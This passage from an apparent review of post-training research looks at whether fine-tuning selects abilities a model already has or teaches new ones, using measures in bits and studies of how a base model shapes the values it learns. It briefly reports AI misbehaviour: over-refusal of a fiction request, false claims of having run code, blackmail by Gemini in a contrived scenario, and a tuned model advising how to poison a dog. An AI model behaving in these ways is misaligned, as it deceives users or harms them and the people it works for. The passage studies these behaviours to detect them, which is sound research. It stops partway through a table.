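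They also compared a copy of Llama-3-8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with a copy tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K maths problems, and the maths version solved 46.5%. On the multi-step questions, the LIMA version scored 21% and the task-tuned version scored 36%.

To see how the extra examples helped, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full dataset.

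It is less clear that the extra examples taught the models to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues write that the models either improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively, and a test score can't distinguish the two. Needing many examples doesn't show that the ability was new, because ordinary training data can be an inefficient way to specify a behaviour the model already has. A model that reasons correctly in one attempt out of ten might need thousands of examples to do it every time. The reinforcement learning runs on a single maths problem, described earlier, also suggest that training can draw out an existing ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the debate has relied on too coarse a distinction between supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

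The clearest case of teaching involves facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 65%. A copy first trained on multi-step questions went from 32% to 81%, though its starting score suggests that some answers were guessable. On questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, the base model went from 12% to 37% and the copy from 27% to 55%. Selection can't explain all of these gains, because the base model's pretraining text didn't contain the events. Fine-tuning can therefore teach, at least when the examples contain the information and the test covers it.

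### Changing only the output layer

If tuning only changes style, changing the last step of the model's computation might be enough to reproduce its effect. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. The last layer of a language model turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next token. They adjusted only that layer in the base model until its probabilities matched those of Llama-2-Chat as closely as possible. The adjustment can make certain words more or less likely, but it can't change how the model combines information from different parts of the text.

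They compared the result with the base model on its own, the base model with Lin's three-example prompt, the base model tuned on LIMA's examples, and the full chat model. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true and informative, and AdvBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Test and model | Base | Three-example prompt | LIMA examples | Output layer only | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
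| GSM8K correct, 7B | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K correct, 13B | 6.6% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 41% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 50% | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful replies on AdvBench, 7B | 66% | 7% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful replies on AdvBench, 13B | 80% | 5% | 82% | 0% | 0% |

Adjusting the output layer alone recovered all of the improvement in safety and, on average, 58% of the improvement in maths. In one problem, the task was to find the total cost of several boxes of pastries. The base model added three of the prices and ignored the quantities. With the adjusted output layer, it worked in steps and got all three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the sum right. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in maths to reasoning and the use of context,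 which the earlier layers perform.

"Superficial" here describes where a change sits in the network, not how much information it holds. The adjustment to the output layer of a model this size has more than a hundred million numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 adapter was far smaller but spread through the network, and it was enough for training on maths with rewards.

Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis for a different reason. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he defends the idea that post-training brings out what a base model can already do, but argues that this behaviour, such as the long chains of reasoning mentioned earlier, goes well beyond style. He says the main counterargument to his view is that post-training teaches specific skills, which people supported by pointing to the very large fine-tuning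 datasets of the early open models. He was closer to the hypothesis in an older Interconnects post, *How RLHF actually works*, where he described reinforcement learning from human feedback as a kind of style transfer that didn't add basic capabilities.

If Lambert is right, tuning could mostly select among existing behaviours, as the hypothesis claims, and still change a great deal about how a model works through a problem or treats a user. Chen's safety results are consistent with this, since changing only the output layer was enough to switch a model from mostly complying with harmful requests to never complying.

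### Base models that have already seen instructions

The conclusions from all these experiments depend on what "base model" means. If a developer put instructions and answers into the pretraining data, a model that becomes an assistant after a few examples may have learned to be one from that data rather than from ordinary writing. Hewitt and colleagues warn that this practice is becoming common. They chose the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B partly because its developers hadn't intentionally included such data. Nobody outside Meta can be sure whether the same is true of Llama-2. Tuning on responses alone gave nearly the same result in both models, which is the best evidence here that deliberately including such data doesn't explain the findings.

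Accidental contamination is harder to rule out, because a very small amount could be enough. If one token in a million of a 5.9-trillion-token pretraining set came from conversations with an assistant, that would be 5.9 million tokens, about eight times the size of the LIMA dataset. Hewitt's rules also had to lower the probability of words such as "I", "We" and "should", because base models used them to refuse requests for no good reason. Those refusals might come from assistant transcripts in the pretraining text, though people on forums also decline to answer questions.

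The problem is worse for newer models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ye and others as evidence that a few examples can adapt a pretrained model to complex tasks. They also restate the hypothesis in terms of program length and take their own measurements on models that include Olmo 3 7B. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions, so a few-example experiment on the finished base model would measure what pretraining and midtraining supply together. In an older post, Lambert guessed that future models might not need separate instruction tuning because developers would put more instruction data into the base model.

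The last few examples supply few bits regardless of when a model first saw instructions, but the timing does matter for where the model's values came from. A tendency to help users could come from human writing in general or from text that a developer chose to include, and the model is equally likely to learn quickly from 1,000 examples in either case.

### Style and conduct

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from graders who compare replies, and graders can be badly wrong about substance. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to the GSM8K problems, using the same judging prompt as Zhou's team. GPT-4o preferred the model tuned on LIMA's examples 84.4% of the time and the model tuned on maths 0.24% of the time, although the maths model was right three times as often. A judge that prefers chatty wrong answers in school arithmetic, where answers can be checked against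 a key, is unlikely to do better at judging whether a model's advice is honest or its help is harmful.

Direct tests of behavior give different results from the win rates. Chen and colleagues found that tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA's examples raised its rate of harmful replies on AdvBench from 66% to 84%. Hewitt and colleagues used the same tuning as their standard of good instruction following. The two are consistent because a model that has learned to answer whatever the user asks will also answer harmful requests. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal.

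Zhou and colleagues tested their model's safety on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few prompts, the true rate for malicious ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The model tended to fail when the intent was implicit. In one case, a user complained that a neighbour's dog barked at night and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural. The model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to dose it.

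A perfect score on AdvBench isn't enough either, since a model that refused every request would get one. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-Chat declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Telling a novelist from someone planning a murder requires judging the individual request, and neither a refusal rate nor a preference for polite replies measures that ability.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to detect with this design. If a tuned model does something harmful on one everyday prompt in a thousand, it has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of getting through all 300 of LIMA's test prompts without doing so. Testers who want to know how a model behaves in unusual situations have to construct them, because sampling more ordinary requests is a slow way to find out.

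## Measurements of how many bits a tuned model needs

The experiments with few examples used interventions measured in different units: 1,000 examples, a prompt of 1,011 tokens, and an adjusted output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put such methods on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits.

### Task complexity

In their definition, a task consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores any answer. For school maths, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is

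C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems, it would need to include everything it uses to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. A second definition gives the program free access to the weights of a model, θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

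The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than choose a cut-off for "simple", because they see no principled way to set one. A high score can require far more bits than a moderate one on the same task, so the hypothesis can hold for the moderate score and fail for the high one. This affects how to interpret the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that scores keep rising with more examples.

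No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, because task complexity includes Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) as a special case. A single example is enough for an upper bound. If a 5,000-bit program solves 72% of the problems, the complexity at 72% is at most 5,000 bits, though a shorter program may exist. Without access to a model, the only obvious bound is the length of a program that includes the model's weights, which is enormous and probably far too high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore measure how little a developer has to add, but not how much information a model contains about a task.

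### Three ways to write a short program

The first kind of program contains training examples, compressed using the language model's own predictions. When the program runs, it decompresses a batch of examples with the model, trains the model on them, and continues to the next batch. After the last batch, it answers the test questions with the tuned model.

Another kind contains the weights of a previously trained LoRA adapter, stored at 16 bits each. In one variant, training also sets the adapter's rank and weight precision to save bits.

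The shortest programs usually contain a compressed prompt and leave the model unchanged. The prompt has a few worked examples, and in one variant it also explains the task, as Lin and colleagues' prompt does.

The program's length includes the Python script but not the public software libraries it imports. A researcher can train an adapter on 395,000 maths examples and count the adapter but not the examples, because the definition concerns the length of the shortest program, not the work of finding it.

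The tests used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Most of the tests used each model as it was after the first stage of its training. For Olmo 3, that was before midtraining, which included instructions, so these tests avoid one of the difficulties with newer base models.

### What a few thousand bits can do

On GSM8K, the school maths test, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

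Most of these bits are probably code. The Python script for the prompt methods takes 3,704 bits. If both programs used prompts, as the shortest ones mostly do, their compressed prompts took up only 654 and 288 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, about 1,800 human comparisons supply 654 bits.

Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as the entire first program, and even the largest programs didn't improve much on 78.4%. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as writing only in lowercase, the models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits.

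Prompts worked best as the shortest programs, small sets of training examples as medium-length ones, and adapters as the longest. The researchers also tried storing a few training batches together with some adjustable weights, but this didn't beat the existing results. They don't know whether that is because their bounds are already close to the true complexity or because the method was poor.

Changing only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, was an inefficient way to describe tuning. With Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, it gave longer programs and lower scores than the alternatives.

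A list of changes to every weight can also be much longer than the data that produced it. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per parameter, which for SmolLM3 would be 3 billion bits. The complete set of maths examples takes only about 30 million bits, or about 76 bits per example. This is far below the earlier estimate of 600 bits for a 200-token demonstration because the answers are easy for a model to predict.

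### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models at different points in training. With random initial weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they added. After pretraining, the best program raised its score to 67.6%, using 5 million bits.

Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its maximum score on the same test, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). This bound is probably very loose. The program seems to have contained a complete tuned copy of the model, since SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. The researchers made such copies by training on the full set of maths examples, which takes up 30 million bits. A program that stored those examples and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

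For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes what the model had already learned in pretraining easy to reach.

One problem with this interpretation is that developers had already used the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training both models, so it isn't surprising that the models needed little further help. The researchers ran the comparison on two other tasks to separate out this effect, but they plot the results without drawing a conclusion.

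The shorter programs also wouldn't show whether post-training selected existing skills or taught new ones, even if the tests had been new to the models. Post-training moves information from the program into the weights, which shortens the program in either case. The better evidence for selection is that a few thousand bits were enough to make a pretrained model solve most of the problems, since a program that short can't contain much arithmetic or English.

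### Excess description length

Task complexity is the length of the shortest description that could work. Donoway and colleagues instead measure excess description length, which is how much information a particular training run takes in that is useful on new examples.

Alice has trained a model on a set of questions and answers, and she wants Bob to have the same model. Bob has the same starting model, the same training procedure and the questions, but not the answers. Alice compresses the first answer using the starting model's predictions and sends it. Bob decompresses it with his identical copy, and both of them train on it. They use the updated model for the second answer, and so on. At the end, Bob can rebuild Alice's model exactly.

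The bits that Alice sends add up to the model's loss on each answer just before it trains on that answer. Some of these bits teach the model something general, and others only specify details that won't help with the next question. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

excess description length = total bits Alice sent − n × (average loss of the finished model on new answers)

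Suppose Alice sends eight answers, using 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 12. If the finished model needs 0.5 bits for each new answer, eight new answers would need 4 bits, so the excess description length is 12 − 4 = 8 bits. The model absorbed 8 bits that help it predict, and the other 4 are noise or patterns it hasn't learned.

The first kind of program stores roughly what Alice's messages contain, but it must also store the questions. A description by examples can therefore be much longer than the useful information in it.

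Random labels have an excess description length of zero. If each answer is a fair coin toss, Alice sends one bit per answer, and the finished model still needs one bit for each new answer, so the two totals cancel. This holds even if the model memorizes every toss in the training set, unless memorizing makes it overconfident. It can then do worse than guessing on new answers, which makes the excess description length negative. Researchers can check a measurement by shuffling the labels in a real dataset and confirming that the value falls to zero.

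### How selection and teaching differ in the theory

Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to predict how the measure should change as a dataset grows. Consider a quiz about 1,000 facts, with each question drawn at random. An answer costs 10 bits for a model that hasn't seen the fact and nothing for one that has. Model A already knows all the facts but doesn't know which of eight styles of answer the developer wants, and one example settles that for 3 bits. Model B knows the style but none of the facts. The expected values are:

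| Examples | A, total bits | A, bits per example | B, total bits | B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 2,646 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.0003 | 9,995 | 1.0 |

For Model A, tuning only selects, so the total stays at 3 bits and the value per example falls from the start. For Model B, tuning has to teach facts. With 100 examples, Alice sends about 952 bits, but the tuned model still lacks 90% of the facts and 100 new answers would take 905 bits, so only 47 bits count as useful. As the examples cover more of the facts, each one contributes more, up to a peak at about 1.8 examples per fact. After that, most examples repeat facts the model has already learned. A value per example that rises before it falls is therefore a sign of teaching.

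Learning the format of the answers can hide this sign. Suppose every answer in Model B's training set begins with "The answer is", and the phrase takes 12 bits the first time and none afterwards. This adds 12 bits to each of Model B's totals, so the value per example becomes 12 with one example, 0.59 with 100 and 2.7 with 1,000. The early fall looks like selection, although the model is being taught 1,000 facts. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format first. The formatting and arithmetic mistakes that Raghavendra and colleagues counted in real models followed a similar pattern.

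The measure also depends on the training procedure. If a lower learning rate makes a model learn more slowly, Alice has to send more bits, so the excess description length is higher even if the finished model is equally good. Researchers therefore have to use the same training procedure when they compare tasks or models.

### Experiments on real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the theory on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, using models of several families and sizes. Reaching a comparable level of performance took orders of magnitude less information on tasks that only required selection than on tasks that required teaching. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance.

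This comparison could be circular if researchers called a task "selection" because it took few bits and then found that selection takes few bits. Donoway and colleagues describe an intervention that avoids this problem. The researchers first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, so they knew what the models had learned. They then measured the information needed for the target task. The task changed from a teaching pattern to a selection pattern, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

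*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the information that fine-tuning can supply by restricting how many parameters can change. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the base model and a version with every parameter trained. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and recovering 95% took between thousands and tens of thousands. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

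At 16 bits each, 10 to 100 parameters hold 160 to 1,600 bits, about the same as the compressed prompts that improved Olmo 3's maths and translation. Specifying which parameters were chosen adds almost no bits, since a short random seed can reproduce the choice. These numbers are also upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer. So few parameters recovered at most half of the gap, and that result isn't typical across tasks.

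### How much an adapter can store

To turn a limit on parameters into a limit on information, we need to know how much each parameter can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn independently from a list of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern that a model could learn from other sequences. For example, if the trained model could encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter had stored the other 504.

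On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5. These figures are lower bounds, because longer training kept increasing them slightly and a better training method might store more. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

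The rank-1 adapter in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning runs could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, roughly 19 times the most its rewards could supply.

In real training, the adapter used far less than its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples after supervised fine-tuning and about 57 after reinforcement learning. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held more than four million. The measured counts exclude whatever the adapter learned about addition in general.

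The same experiment tested what happens when the base model has almost no chance of giving the right answer. The researchers added invented records to the training data, with questions such as what a certain user's code was. The answers were random two-digit or eight-digit numbers that the model could learn only from training. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number when the record appeared once, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

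Reinforcement learning stored none of these numbers. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the model made 1,536 guesses, and at most 10 were right. It never guessed an eight-digit number correctly. The base model needed an average of 9.1 bits to encode a two-digit code, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 550, so we would expect about three correct guesses. Rewarding so few guesses had very little effect.

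### Comparing the measures

The three measures can give different results for the same training run. Suppose a developer labels each of 1,000 questions by coin toss, and an adapter memorizes all the labels. The adapter has stored 1,000 bits, but the excess description length is zero because none of those bits help with new questions. For task complexity, a longer program gains nothing, because no program can do better than chance on new questions.

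Estimates of task complexity are always too high, while adapter storage underestimates capacity. Excess description length is an estimate for one training procedure, not a bound on either quantity, and it varies somewhat at random between datasets.

Pretraining also affects the measures differently. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored slightly more on a frozen network with random weights than on a pretrained one, once training could also adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs. In the task complexity measurements, accuracy on GSM8K was 1.1% with a random network and 67.6% with a pretrained one. Pretraining makes each bit in an adapter more useful by supplying most of what the task requires, but it doesn't give the adapter more space.

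Despite these differences, the results for selection all involve a tiny fraction of the data that developers normally use for tuning. A few hundred bits in a prompt, up to 1,600 bits in randomly chosen parameters, or a few bits in a single example could each produce a large improvement.

The measures agree less closely on what limits an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning when they have to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in selection, and more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. The teaching threshold is close to the storage capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, so adapters may be running out of space. In selection, they fall behind when they are at most about 5% full, so something other than space must be the limit, perhaps how easily training can find the right change. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open.

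It is also unclear whether selection and teaching are distinct processes. *Bits That Count* describes them as having different signatures, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues find a continuous trade-off between program length and score. For Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, the step from the base model to 72.2% looks like selection. The next six points may have required teaching, or they may have been available in the base model but difficult to describe in a short program. Upper bounds on program length can't settle this, because finding a long program doesn't rule out a shorter one.

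### Skills and values

Almost all of these measurements are about skills. Maths and translation have correct or reference answers, and IFEval checks whether models follow rules, such as those on the use of commas. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. Donoway and colleagues limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to preference training would need further work.

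The definition of task complexity could be applied to a model's behavior, given a rule for scoring it. For example, a prompt of roughly 3,000 bits written by Lin and colleagues prevented most of Llama-2-7B's harmful replies to the AdvBench requests. Adding a few thousand bits for the script gives a rough upper bound on the complexity of that result.

The bound is only as meaningful as the scoring rule. An arithmetic answer key is the same whoever writes it, but the writer of a scoring rule for values has to decide what counts as good conduct, and the length of the program doesn't include the information in that decision.

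Excess description length has a different weakness here, because it averages over typical inputs and so gives little weight to rules that rarely apply. If learning a rule saves 5 bits on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing on the others, it improves the average by only 0.005 bits per example. A rule for responding to requests for help covering up a crime might be this rare and still be one of the most important things that tuning teaches.

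Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, come closer to measuring what a model favours. They fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a random fraction of an adapter's parameters to change. They hypothesised that a model with a hidden tendency towards the behaviour would need a smaller fraction. For example, an earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training only 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

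A result with Google's Gemma 3 suggests that the method detects more than ability. Other researchers had found that the 27-billion-parameter version expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the adapter was enough to bring this out in ordinary replies, though the model needed 15 to 25% in a separate comparison. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek, which it could presumably already do if asked. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which didn't show distress, needed more than 25% to match the level of distress they reached when fully trained.

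These fractions are much larger than the 10 to 100 parameters that were enough for some skills, but the comparison isn't fair because Kane and colleagues count what it takes to make a behaviour appear broadly after 100 steps of training, and they express it as a fraction of the full adapter, not in bits. They also chose the behaviours in advance, so their method can test for a suspected tendency but can't list a model's tendencies.

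## Tracking a model's values through its training stages

In their history of preference training, Lambert and colleagues list developers' unstated assumptions. One, about reward models, is that "The only preferences embedded in the model are from the specifically collected training data." If this were true, two reward models trained on the same comparisons would favour the same things, whichever language model each had started from. Lambert and colleagues doubted the assumption and urged developers to vary the base model and test its effect.

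Another reason for doubt is that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well. A reward model trained on labels about recipes and Python scripts still has to score a reply about whether to move home to care for a parent, and its score will probably depend on the language model it started from.

### Reward models with different starting points

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They recorded how highly each model scored various one-word answers to 54 variants of one question. Half the variants asked about the greatest thing, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half about the worst. The researchers used a dictionary from psychology to sort the answers into agency words, such as "success"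 and "skills", which concern an individual's goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

On prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. On prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The gaps were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

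In both model families, words about relationships (communion) outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Results with a dictionary of moral terms were less clear. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, both when ranking the best things and when ranking the worst. A model that valued authority should rank those words low among the worst things, so the Llama-based models may tend to rank them highly whichever question is asked.

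Publicly released reward models differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model moved in the opposite direction, scoring "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The labels moved both models towards a common point, but neither reached it after 77,000 comparisons.

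More data helped reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third starting model, from the Qwen family, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and 106,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases too.

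The labels weren't about agency and communion, so most of their information, up to 100,000 bits in total, was about other things. That is why the total seems large for bringing two models together on that one pair of values.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same questions. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The test statistic was 43.2 for the pretrained pair and 58.3 for the tuned pair, on the same number of observations, so there is no sign that either developer's post-training reduced the split.

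They also turned the formula for preference training backwards. If tuning multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β), then

score = β × ln(P_tuned / P_start) + a constant for the prompt

and any two models define a reward function that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio is unreliable for tokens that both models consider absurd, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score then ranked all ten words in its top ten. For the reward function that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing was "Freedom". The lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models,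 which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

The base model therefore influences preference training in two ways, by setting the starting probabilities and by affecting the reward model's scores. Christian and colleagues didn't tune a language model against their reward models, so their experiments don't show how much of the bias would reach a chatbot's replies.

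### Honesty and kindness under eight recipes

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harm, using either DPO or PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model. Every run included supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies before the preference stage.

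The test came from a psychology experiment on politeness. Someone has baked a cake, and an expert privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model then picks what the expert would say from eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted these choices with a cognitive model that treats each one as a compromise between three aims: giving true information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker.

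Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with both datasets and both algorithms. As one would expect, UltraFeedback, whose designers wanted truthful and instruction-following replies, raised the weight on information, while Anthropic's data raised the weight on the listener's feelings. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model set the trajectory and the feedback data shifted it, without making the two models converge.

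The one exception was the fitted model's estimate of how honest, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO brought all four of its runs to about 0.7. All four used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and whose training data included data from both datasets. Sharing a reward model may have made the runs converge, and if so, the reward model overrode the influence of the starting model.

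### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Both studies trained models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) instead started from pretrained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the models' stances throughout post-training. They used 550 questions on 11 contested topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

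The researchers fine-tuned each base model on one of two sets of demonstrations. WildChat contains about 256,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains about 47,000 synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca raised it by one point and increased the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The shift with WildChat was complete within 9% of the training run, or about 69,000 examples. It may have happened much sooner, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 64,000 examples.

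The demonstrations expressed stances, although neither dataset was assembled to teach opinions. GPT-4o rated 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced answers. The chatbot in those conversations was GPT-3.5, so part of what looked like a moderate view on immigration was probably a tendency to refuse, learned from another company's model.

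Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO (a simplified relative of DPO), with about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's data. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which understates some of their results. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and support for immigration by 18, and PPO raised support for climate action by 20. All three increases are larger than the 15 points that Alpaca added on immigration.

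Still, the models could learn little about these topics from the comparisons, because the chosen and rejected replies usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, provides similar evidence about behaviour. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning, because all the models went through both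 stages.

Removing the demonstrations that show a bad trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait, according to Google DeepMind's follow-up post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* The post examines three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning alone and that other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. A trait that survives filtering could come from examples that carry it less visibly, or from pretraining, with ordinary demonstrations bringing it out.

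### Cases where preference training moved opinions

The best-known evidence that later training changes a model's opinions dates from before ChatGPT-style tuning became standard. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they scored how closely the model's probabilities over the answers matched the answers of 60 US demographic groups, with 1 meaning an exact match.

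| Group | GPT-3 base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-003) |
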